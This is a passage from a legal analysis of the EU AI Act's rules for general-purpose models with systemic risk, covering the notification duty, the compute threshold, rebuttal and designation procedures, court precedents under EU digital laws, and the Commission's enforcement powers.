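The duties also differ. Toy law sets safety results that an assessor can check, while Article 55 mostly requires providers to do certain work, such as evaluating the model. It does require an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, but it does not define how much systemic risk may remain when a model goes on sale. An outside certifier could check that a provider had done the work, but the chapter contains no standard for certifying that the model was safe enough.

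The rules leave out national supervision for a reason the presidency gave openly in October and November 2023. It argued that foundation models needed a new, centralised system of oversight, while national authorities should go on supervising AI systems. In the October note, it explained that the models' complexity and capability made it important to concentrate expertise in one place.

Several features of the chapter have no counterpart in the framework, including the two tiers, the computation threshold and the Commission's power to designate a model. Kutterer traces the tiers to the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which puts general duties on all platforms and heavier ones on the very largest. In the October note, the presidency had also borrowed from that law, basing its vetted testers on "trusted flaggers", organisations that report illegal content and whose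 reports platforms must handle first.

### The Digital Markets Act

The notification procedure came from a different branch of EU law. The *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that run services such as search engines, social networks and operating systems. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it passes certain financial thresholds and its service has had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

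Under Article 3(3) of the Digital Markets Act, a company that meets the gatekeeper thresholds must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within 2 months after those thresholds are met". Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires notification "without delay and in any event within two weeks after that requirement is met". The rebuttal clauses, Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act and Article 52(2) of the AI Act, match even more closely. Both let a company "present, with its notification, sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally, although it meets" the criteria, the classification should not apply. These arguments must concern the circumstances in which the service operates under the Digital Markets Act, and the specific characteristics of the model under the AI Act.

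Wording this close is strong evidence of copying. The user numbers in the October note also suggest copying, since 10,000 and 45 million both appear in the Digital Markets Act. The November text kept 10,000 business users as a second ground for presuming that a model posed systemic risk. The presidency did not name a source for the presumption and rebuttal when it first suggested them in October. Kutterer pointed out the resemblance in January 2024. She contrasted this approach with that of the Digital Services Act, under which a platform has to go to court to challenge its designation.

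The negotiators copied only part of the Digital Markets Act's procedure for designating gatekeepers. Under that act, the Commission has 45 working days to designate a gatekeeper once it has complete information, and it may reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. The company has six months after designation to comply with the main duties. Article 52 of the AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer to a rebuttal, does not use the "manifestly" test and provides no grace period.

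The procedure's origin in the Digital Markets Act may also explain why notification carries no waiting period. A company that notifies under that act has already had tens of millions of users for years, so there is no launch to delay. The Commission uses the notice to identify whom to supervise. The AI Act applies the same kind of notice to models that may not yet be on the market, without adding a pause like the six months for e-cigarettes. This explanation is an inference from the texts, and neither of the presidency's notes discusses a waiting period for models.

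### How much product law explains

No public body has to approve a model because the Act is based on product law. Most goods under the New Legislative Framework need no permit. The Commission built its 2021 proposal on that framework, and later drafts rearranged duties within it without adding a permit for models, so negotiators never had one to remove. The presidency's notes contain no record of an argument about such a permit.

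The framework does not explain why there is no conformity assessment, since applying it in full would have required at least a self-assessment. It also does not explain the notification and rebuttal procedure, which came from the Digital Markets Act.

The negotiators recorded reasons that only partly explain why the Act requires no assessment of general-purpose models before release. In October the presidency wrote that knowledge of systemic risks, and of the tools to address them, was "still evolving", and proposed a voluntary code of conduct in response. It used computation as a proxy for the capabilities of the most advanced models because, it said, there were not yet tools to predict and measure them. The November text defined systemic-risk models partly as those whose outputs "may not be known and understood" at release. Italy, France and Germany objected to untested norms, and also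 wanted to spare companies administrative burdens so that European developers could compete. These reasons help explain why the legislators did not write fixed technical requirements into the Act, and a conformity assessment needs something fixed to assess against. But nobody wrote down that they had considered an assessment for models and rejected it for this reason.

Commentators have suggested other reasons. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the governments' change of course to pressure from national AI companies, such as Aleph Alpha and the French developer Mistral. These companies feared falling further behind American and Chinese rivals. Kutterer infers that the need for a quick agreement and the debate over existential risk probably shaped the unclear definitions of systemic risk, and that legislators may have allowed rebuttals because so little was known about the risks specific to highly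 capable models.

It is harder to establish why the vetted testers were dropped. Lobbying is a plausible cause, since Aleph Alpha had objected to them and its government then led the opposition to binding rules. The timing makes this less certain, because the presidency had already made outside testing optional on 7 November, two days before the working party meeting at which the talks broke down. It may have been responding to objections that governments had raised in private, or to the practical difficulty of finding and vetting enough testers. The presidency gave no reason for the change in its note of 28 November.

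## When a provider must notify the Commission

Under Article 52(1), the Commission should first formally learn of a systemic-risk model from its provider, often while the model is still in training or before training has begun. Article 52(1) covers when the provider must give notice, what the notice must contain, and what the Commission may do if no notice arrives.

### What triggers the duty

The duty to notify in Article 52(1) depends on "the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", which is that the model has high-impact capabilities. The threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has them. Read literally, the duty would therefore also cover a company whose model matched the best in the world using less computation.

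The Commission reads the duty to notify more narrowly. A footnote in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) recognises only two triggers until the Commission adds other indicators by delegated act. The first is that the model's training computation has passed or will pass 10^25 operations. The second is that a firm modifies someone else's model, one with high-impact capabilities, using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the firm does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for modification is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A firm that downloads a systemic-risk model and uses 4 × 10^24 operations to adapt it may therefore have to notify, although that amount is well below 10^25.

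Counting operations is practical because a company can do it before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do. But a count can miss capable models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the guidelines let the developer leave out the computation that trained the larger model. The small model may inherit much of the larger one's ability and still fall below 10^25. The European Commission writes in its published answers on the Act that it does not expect notice of models below the threshold unless it has designated them, so it has to find out about strong distilled models by other means.

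The duty falls on "the relevant provider". This wording is awkward before release because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. The guidelines therefore base the duty on the company's intentions. Companies should notify the Commission if they are training a systemic-risk model, or planning to, "with a view to placing the model on the market".

### When the two weeks begin

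The provider must notify the Commission "without delay" and within two weeks at most. The two weeks start when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The Act does not specify who must know this, but in practice only the provider could.

The legislators chose the earlier starting point because companies can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. *Recital 112*, a page of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act, explains that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate the computing resources in advance. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total compute before they start the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities, because planning and allocation are done by then. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks can begin before the model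 exists in any usable form.

The duty to notify also requires less certainty under the guidelines than under the Act. Under Article 52(1), the provider must know that the model *will* meet the requirement, but under the guidelines, notice may be due once the provider can reasonably foresee that this is "reasonably likely". Suppose a company has reserved its chips but thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it will abandon the run. It would probably have to notify under the guidelines but could dispute this under the Act, and the courts would have to decide. A cautious company would send the notice anyway, since it takes little work to prepare.

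A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep checking, both during training and for as long as the model is in use. One reason is that the estimate may be too low. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 operations that is accurate to within 30 per cent is consistent with a true figure of 1.04 × 10^25. Another is that later work on the model counts towards the total. Training a model with 160 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) takes about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, so its developer does not have to notify the Commission. If the developer decides after release to use another 6 × 10^23 operations to improve the model, the total will reach 1.02 × 10^25, and it has two weeks from that decision to give notice. The Commission would then learn about a systemic-risk model that customers were already using.

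The Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as the same model, whatever name the provider sells it under. Article 52 does not require a second notice when a provider improves a model it has already notified, whereas a substantial change to an e-cigarette requires a new one. A company could notify once and release several increasingly capable versions over the following year. The Commission says this definition gives legal certainty, because nobody has yet found a good way to separate minor changes from major ones. It also concedes that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is a new model.

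### A worked example

For some large language models, the guidelines suggest a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from using roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction from each token and four to correct the parameters afterward. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

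Suppose a company plans a dense model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

On 1 February the company settles this design and allocates the computing time. Training starts on 1 March and runs for 60 days at a steady 2 × 10^23 operations a day. The company releases the model in the EU in mid-July.

| Date | Event | Operations so far |
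|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company fixes the design and allocates the computing time | 0 |
| 15 February | Two weeks to notify run out | 0 |
| 1 March | Training starts | 0 |
| 19 April | Day 50: training reaches the threshold | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 29 April | Day 60: training ends | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Mid-July | Release | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The provider must notify the Commission by mid-February, two weeks before training starts and about five months before release. If the two-week notification period began only when the model actually crossed the threshold, the deadline would be 3 May, after training had finished. Because the period can begin when it "becomes known" that the model will cross the threshold, the deadline is about eleven weeks earlier.

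The guidelines expect an estimate before the run begins, so the company would find it hard to claim ignorance after 1 March. It might argue that 1 February is too early, because engineers often change a design up to the last moment. Even if the notice period started on 1 March, notice would be due by 15 March, four months before release.

The company could also calculate the same total from its hardware, using the guidelines' second formula, C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the average share of that speed it achieves. About 5,800 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that peak for 60 days, perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations. This supports the recital's reasoning about planning, because a company that reserves those chips for two months has largely fixed its total before training begins.

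### What the notice contains

The notice must include "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". Under the guidelines, this mainly means the estimated computation, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The company in the example would report 1.2 × 10^25 operations and explain that it multiplied the number of parameters by the number of tokens by six. Providers file the notice through a secure platform called EU SEND, and the Commission supplies a template and technical instructions.

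Neither Article 52(1) nor the guidelines' account of the notice mentions safety tests, expected capabilities, planned safeguards or a release date. A company that wants to contest the classification has to add evidence about capabilities, but other companies can send little more than a compute estimate and the method used to calculate it. The company in the example could not have supplied test results in February anyway, because it did not yet have a model to test.

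The omission of a release date from the notice is harder to defend. Under Recital 112, the notice is valuable because it lets the AI Office "anticipate the placing on the market" of systemic-risk models. The office can learn from a computation figure that a powerful model is coming, but it has to ask for the release date.

### Being told is not a veto

Notifying the Commission does not start a standstill period. The company in the example may begin training the same day it files, and may release the model in July whether or not the AI Office has replied. Article 52 requires the Commission to answer only if the provider has argued against the classification, and even then the provider's duties still apply and the release can go ahead.

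A provider that notifies the Commission has met one duty, but the notice does not prove that its risk assessment, security or documentation is adequate. If the AI Office later finds fault with any of these, the provider cannot cite the Commission's silence as approval.

According to the guidelines, a model enters the upper tier when it meets the condition. For the company in the example, this happens on 19 April, two months after the filing deadline. The model would enter the tier on the same day if the company had sent no notice, because the notice only informs the Commission of the model's status.

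Notification differs most clearly from a veto when the authority does nothing. A medicine stays off the market if its regulator doesn't act, and an e-cigarette maker still has to wait six months, but if the AI Office never reads the February notice, the model is still released in July as planned. Under Article 52, a staff shortage reduces the scrutiny a model gets before release instead of delaying the company, as it would under a permit system, and this matters because the AI Office has so few evaluators.

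Advance notice is still useful to an authority without a veto. Five months is long enough to research a developer, find outside experts and arrange talks. The guidelines encourage "close informal cooperation" during training, partly to make sure that models reach the market on time, but companies can decline to cooperate informally. In March 2026, an AI Office official complained that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for MLex. The complaint suggests that goodwill was limited before the Commission could fine anyone, though it does not show that companies had failed to notify, because the official's example was the mandatory summary of training data.

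The case for a waiting period is strongest for open-source models. Recital 112 describes early notice as "especially important" for them because, after release, the measures needed to ensure compliance "may be more difficult to implement". Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's parameters, the developer cannot take the copies back. The legislators responded by asking for early notice, but did not add even a short waiting period for these models.

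### Failure to notify

Under the last sentence of Article 52(1), if the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that it was not notified about, it "may decide to designate it" but does not have to. According to the guidelines, the provider's duties in such a case run from the moment the model met the condition, not from the date of the decision. A provider that fails to notify therefore gains no lawful exemption and also risks a fine for that failure.

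That risk was absent in the first year, although the Commission could already designate models. The Commission gave companies that were already training a systemic-risk model when the rules took effect, or were planning to, two weeks from that date to notify it. It classed notification as one of the straightforward duties and expected companies to do it "without any further delay".

The larger difficulty is detecting undeclared models, because training takes place on private hardware and companies need not publish how much computation they used. The Commission has several ways to discover such models. Its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with model providers and another for companies that build on their models. It also reported that the scientific panel, whose 60 experts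 can send qualified alerts, had held its first meeting.

The AI Office can also ask companies for information directly. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so by then the office had some idea of which companies belonged in the upper tier. The requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly those not yet in informal contact with the office, according to press reports summarized in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) on the German site KIberblick. Such requests work best on companies the office already knows about. A developer nobody has heard of could still train a model above the threshold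 unnoticed, although it would need thousands of chips.

### The missing public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property and trade secrets, but sets no deadline for the first list. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty took effect.

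The press release on enforcement did not mention such a list, though it did announce a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Cornelißen cites a report by the German technology site heise that the Commission declined in September 2026 to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU. A list under Article 52(6) would not have to include every version, but it would have provided some of this information.

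Confidentiality could justify some omissions. The company in the example would not want its rivals to learn in April about a large model due in July, so the Commission could reasonably wait until release to name it. That reason hardly applies to models that companies already advertise to millions of people. The Commission's broad definition of a model may be another obstacle, because one entry could cover several products with different names. The transition rules also complicate matters, because a version released in 2026 may descend from a model placed on the market before August 2025, whose provider has until August 2027 to comply.

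Without a list, a software firm that builds on a model has no official source to check whether the model's provider must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. A researcher who suspects that a company has failed to notify the Commission has no official record to check either. Both have to rely on outside estimates of training computation or on what the provider chooses to disclose.

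## How a provider can contest classification or designation

A provider's options for contesting its model's place in the upper tier depend on how the model got there. If the model crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations, the provider can try to rebut the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designated the model, the provider can ask for reassessment later. Both rebuttal and designation can end in a Commission decision that a model poses systemic risk, but they differ in who has to prove the case and when the extra duties begin.

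| | Rebuttal, Article 52(2) and (3) | Designation, Article 52(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The provider, in its notification | The Commission, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert |
| Who must prove the case | The provider | The Commission |
| Systemic-risk duties while the Commission decides | Apply | Do not apply yet |
| Deadline for the Commission | None | None |
| Right to request reassessment | None in Article 52 | After six months |

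### Rebutting the presumption

The provider must send its arguments with its notification, so it has at most two weeks to prepare them. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and show that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of producing evidence on the provider.

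A provider's most promising argument is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, because the Commission accepts that a model without them poses no systemic risk. The provider should send what it knows about the model's capabilities, including results on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). If the provider has not finished training the model, it can send forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from the performance of smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and training techniques, as well as the kinds of input and output it handles, the tools it will use and how much text it can process at once.

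The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, a standard that rises as models improve. It also considers how far the training computation exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations therefore has an easier case to make than one whose model used 10^26, even if their forecasts are similar.

A provider could instead concede that its model has high-impact capabilities and argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The guidelines make this difficult because they exclude any argument based on safeguards, whether existing or planned. A company cannot leave the upper tier because its model refuses questions about biological weapons, although it can count that safeguard towards its duty to mitigate risks. The exclusion makes sense, since a company that left the tier because of its safeguards would no longer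 have a duty under Article 55 to test them. But the guidelines give no example of a "specific characteristic" that would make a model with frontier capabilities safe enough to leave the tier.

The strength of evidence a provider needs is open to dispute. Under Article 52(3), the Commission rejects arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission asks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That test comes from the Digital Markets Act, and the legislators left it out of Article 52, so a provider could argue that the Commission has raised the standard without the legislators' consent.

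Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons. The guidelines base these rights on Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, but do not specify how long the provider has to respond. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, gives companies facing a fine at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, but its procedural rules cover only fines and model evaluations, not decisions under Article 52.

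The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. Article 52, in the Commission's consolidated text, sets no deadline for this decision, so a slow one can cost the provider money even when the provider is right.

Acceptance is also provisional. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that the information behind the decision was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also leave the acceptance in place and designate the model on other grounds.

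### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, including a distilled model that stays below the threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, although an alert that a model belongs in the upper tier would be a more obvious reason to designate it. This omission should matter little, because the Commission can still act on such an alert on its own initiative.

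To decide whether a model qualifies, the Commission uses Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces its seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training, or related measures such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
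- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

The annex does not weight the criteria, and it sets a threshold only for reach. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so a model need not score highly on all seven criteria. The European Commission writes in its published answers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents. A model meets the reach threshold, and is presumed to have a high impact on the market, once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. The Commission has to justify a designation, but this presumption leaves it less to prove for widely used models.

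Because the criteria are so open, a company below the threshold cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. The Commission can specify and update the criteria by delegated act, but Bertuzzi (2026), citing an internal document, reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that it had given this work low priority for the year. The Commission can also draw on six external studies on classifying models, which it has published but which do not bind it (European Commission, 2025). They include one on identifying high-impact capabilities and another by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

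The guidelines mention a right to be heard only for rebuttals, but Article 41 of the Charter gives everyone that right before an EU institution takes an individual measure against them. The Commission would therefore be unwise to designate a model without first hearing its provider.

The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. There is no transition period, so a company that has never carried out a systemic risk assessment needs to do one immediately. But if a provider failed to notify the Commission, its duties date back to when its model met the condition.

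### Asking for reassessment

Under Article 52(5), a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation no earlier than six months after the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". An argument that the provider overlooked before the designation does not qualify. A large fall in the number of users might qualify, as might the release of a new generation of far more capable models.

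The Commission must take the request into account, but it "may decide" whether to reassess the model and has no deadline for replying. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the provider can ask again six months after that decision.

Article 52(5) gives a provider the right to request reassessment only if the Commission designated its model under Article 52(4). A provider that tried to rebut the presumption and failed has no equivalent right, and neither does one whose model the Commission designated because the provider failed to notify. This is a weakness in the Act, because a model near the frontier in 2026 may be mediocre by 2028. A provider with a model designated under Article 52(4) can cite that change in its request, while one whose model crossed the threshold can write to the Commission but cannot demand a new decision. The Commission could help all such providers at once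 by raising the threshold.

### Going to court

A provider can challenge the rejection of its rebuttal, or a designation, by bringing an action for annulment in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. It has two months from notification of the decision to do so under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, plus ten days under the court's rules. The judges can annul an unlawful decision but do not classify the model themselves, so the Commission would have to decide again. In technical matters, EU courts usually check for manifest errors, wrong facts, poor reasoning and breaches of procedure, and leave the expert judgement to the Commission.

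A provider needs a decision to challenge, but one that notifies the Commission without contesting the classification may never receive one, because its model enters the upper tier automatically. A provider whose rebuttal goes unanswered can use Article 265 of the treaty. The provider must first formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission has not stated its position within two months, the provider has another two months to sue for failure to act. This remedy is slow, but Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a rebuttal and offers no other remedy for its silence.

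Under Article 278 of the treaty, the decision stays in force during a court challenge unless the judges suspend it. The same applies on appeal, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) notes in its press material. To obtain a suspension, a company must show a plausible case, urgency and a balance of interests in its favour. The Verge reported that in February 2024 the General Court refused to suspend the designation of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, under the Digital Markets Act because the company had not shown urgency. In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish an archive of advertisements, but the Court of Justice reversed that order in March 2024.

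### How courts have treated similar challenges

No court has yet ruled on the classification of an AI model. The closest precedents concern the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which both influenced Chapter V. The Digital Services Act sets the threshold for a "very large online platform" at 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, disputed the Commission's count of its users. Only people who saw information from outside sellers counted, and Zalando estimated that there were about 30 million of them, based on those sellers' share of its sales. The Commission counted all of the site's users, more than 83 million. The General Court sided with the Commission on 3 September 2025. Zalando could not separate the users who had seen outside sellers' information from those who had not, so the Commission could count everyone, according to the Court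 of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025). Zalando appealed on six grounds, including that the judges had reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

The ruling shows the risk to AI companies of contesting the presumption with thin evidence. A model's developer has the test results and training records, and the AI Office may have neither. A developer that has not run the tests that would distinguish its model from the most advanced models is in much the same position as Zalando, and the AI Act puts the burden of proof on it more clearly than the Digital Services Act did on Zalando.

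Amazon challenged the rule itself, arguing that singling out platforms by size breached fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and equality before the law. Pingen (2025) records in *GC*, a note for the legal journal eucrim, that Amazon had itself reported more than 45 million users. The General Court dismissed the case on 19 November 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Amazon's action against the Commission's decision designating the platform Amazon Store* (2025), the legislature had broad discretion and made no manifest error in considering that platforms above the threshold could pose systemic risks. The judges accepted that compliance might be expensive but found the interference justified.

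A company that challenged the 10^25 threshold would probably meet the same deference. Its argument would be somewhat better than Amazon's in one respect, because user numbers measure fairly directly how many people a platform can expose to illegal goods, while training computation measures what a model can do only indirectly, and less reliably each year as training methods improve. But the AI Act lets providers rebut the presumption, which makes the threshold easier to defend as proportionate.

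Both sides appealed in the Amazon case. *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (Tar, 2026) reported the company's appeal in February. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), the Commission argues that the judges should not have let Amazon use a plea of illegality, which allows a company challenging a decision to also contest the law behind it. This matters for the AI Act because the time limit for challenging the Act directly expired in 2024, so a provider that wants the General Court to examine the computation threshold would now have to use the same kind of plea.

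The ByteDance case is the closest parallel to a rebuttal under Article 52(2), because the Digital Markets Act also lets companies argue that they are exceptions. ByteDance argued that TikTok did not yet have the entrenched and durable position the law requires, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hearing*. The Commission designated ByteDance a gatekeeper in September 2023, and the General Court dismissed its challenge on 17 July 2024. Crofts (2026) reported in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status* that, at the appeal hearing in May 2026, the company argued it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not disprove it.

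On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi would require a "high degree of plausibility" from the company. Raising doubts would not be enough, as ByteDance wanted it to be, but the company would not have to reach the near-certainty that the word "manifestly" might suggest. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the judges, who had not ruled by early December.

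If Biondi's standard is adopted, the Commission will find it hard to demand more from AI providers, because its guidelines borrow the wording Biondi interpreted and Article 52 lacks the word that made that wording so strict. The Commission could answer that Article 52(3) requires the provider to "demonstrate" that its model poses no systemic risk, which sounds more demanding than showing that this is plausible.

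Apple also lost its challenge on 8 July 2026, when the General Court upheld its gatekeeper designation for the App Store and iOS, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The judges agreed with the Commission that the App Store is a single service across Apple's devices because every version connects app developers with users. An AI company might face a similar argument if it tried to split one model into several products, because the Commission already treats every version from the same large training run as one model.

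Companies have had more success contesting a designation before the Commission decides than afterwards. In September 2023 it accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gateways of the kind the Digital Markets Act targets, although all three met its thresholds. Court cases are also slow. Zalando waited more than two years for its first judgment and Apple almost three, and in that time an AI provider may have replaced the model in dispute.

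### A weak model just over the threshold

A hypothetical company plans a model for legal and administrative texts in all the EU's official languages. Training will take 1.1 × 10^25 operations. On a demanding reasoning test, the leading models score 90 per cent, and the company expects its own to score 55.

The provider must notify the Commission in February 2027, before training starts, so it has no test results for the model to send. Instead, it trains several smaller versions, uses their scores to forecast the full model's score, and attaches the forecast to its notice. It adds that the model will handle only text and use no outside tools. It also says the model will refuse dangerous requests, but the Commission will disregard this because it is a safeguard.

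The company should succeed under the Act's definition, because a model that scores 55 does not match leading models that score 90. If the Commission found no fault with the forecast but rejected it anyway, it would have to rely on the training computation, which exceeds the threshold by only 10%. The word "exceptionally" in the Act makes success less certain. As training runs grow, many ordinary models will cross 10^25 operations, and the Commission may hesitate to set a precedent that most of their developers could use.

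The company releases the model in July, before the Commission has answered. By then it must have met the same duties as any other provider in the upper tier. The Commission accepts the rebuttal in October and the extra duties end, but the company has already paid for most of the work. It might have done better to avoid the presumption by cutting the training run by a tenth, to 9.9 × 10^24 operations.

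By early 2028, 14,000 law firms and other businesses in the EU have registered to use the model, and the Commission designates it on 1 March because of its reach. This time the Commission must justify its decision, but it can presume a high impact on the market because the model has more than 10,000 business users.

The company can object that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Commission has already accepted the model lacks. The Commission can reply that Article 51 allows designation for equivalent capabilities "or an impact", and that Recital 111 treats reach as a separate ground. The Commission's reading is probably stronger, because the company's reading would make the words about impact almost redundant. But the definition supports the company, and only the EU courts can settle the conflict.

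The company has until 11 May 2028 to sue. It cannot request reassessment until 1 September, so it must decide whether to challenge the original designation before it knows whether reassessment will work. Suppose it asks in September because its business users have fallen to 6,000. If the Commission reassesses the model and confirms the designation on 1 December, the company can ask again from 1 June 2029. It could also challenge the December decision in court. Throughout, it must carry out the systemic-risk duties unless a judge suspends them.

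### Decisions so far

By early December 2026, no designation of an AI model and no successful rebuttal was publicly known. Providers may still have tried to rebut a classification. The Commission does not have to publish its replies to rebuttals, and a model whose provider succeeded would be absent from the list of systemic-risk models, which has not been published.

Some disagreements may also end without a formal decision. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" for checking compliance. The largest developers have little reason to contest their classification, since they would have to argue that their models lag behind their competitors' models.

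## What the Commission can do once a model is on the market

A model's classification determines its provider's duties. To enforce them, the Commission can request information, evaluate the model, request measures up to a recall, and fine the provider. The Act requires only some of these steps to follow a set order, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an analysis for the American site Lawfare, describes a sequence designed to escalate. The Commission must gather information before it tests a model for compliance, and must test the model before it requests extra safeguards against systemic risk. It can fine a provider for breaking the rules without first gathering information or testing the model.

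| Article | Power | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | None for documents that the Act already requires; the Commission must need anything else to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it | The information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks at EU level |
| 93 | Request measures, including restriction, withdrawal and recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; extra safeguards also require an evaluation that raised serious concern |
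| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider broke the rules or refused to cooperate, intentionally or negligently |

### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information the Commission needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach to do this. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its work.

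Each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum time for replying. Under the Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, a provider may ask for an extension before the deadline expires. The provider must give reasons, and the Commission considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. Lawyers may reply for a provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

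Article 91 obliges the provider to supply the requested information, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not. The AI Office caused some confusion about this by heading its first requests "Simple request for information", the title that Mätzler quotes. In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request without penalty, although it risks a fine if it answers misleadingly, and it has to answer only when the Commission asks by formal decision.

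Article 91 does not distinguish between the two kinds of request, but in practice the Commission seems to have kept something like the two steps. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a new one, and a company that ignores the new one risks a fine. The Act's wording would allow the Commission to start proceedings for a fine after the first request. Sending a second delays the proceedings by a few weeks but makes it harder for the company to claim that it misunderstood.

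Providers that have not signed the Code of Practice can expect more of these requests. Christoph notes that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories greater trust and warns other providers that they will have to supply more detail. Meta is the best-known developer that has not signed the code.

### Testing the model

A provider answering an information request gives its own account of its model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can check that account by evaluating the model itself. The Office must first consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, but the Board cannot veto the evaluation.

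The office can evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. A provider that has answered every question fully could argue that this condition is not met. The office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, whether or not it has requested information before. The Act gives a qualified alert from the scientific panel as an example of when it might do so, but the words "in particular" before that example mean that the office need not wait for an alert.

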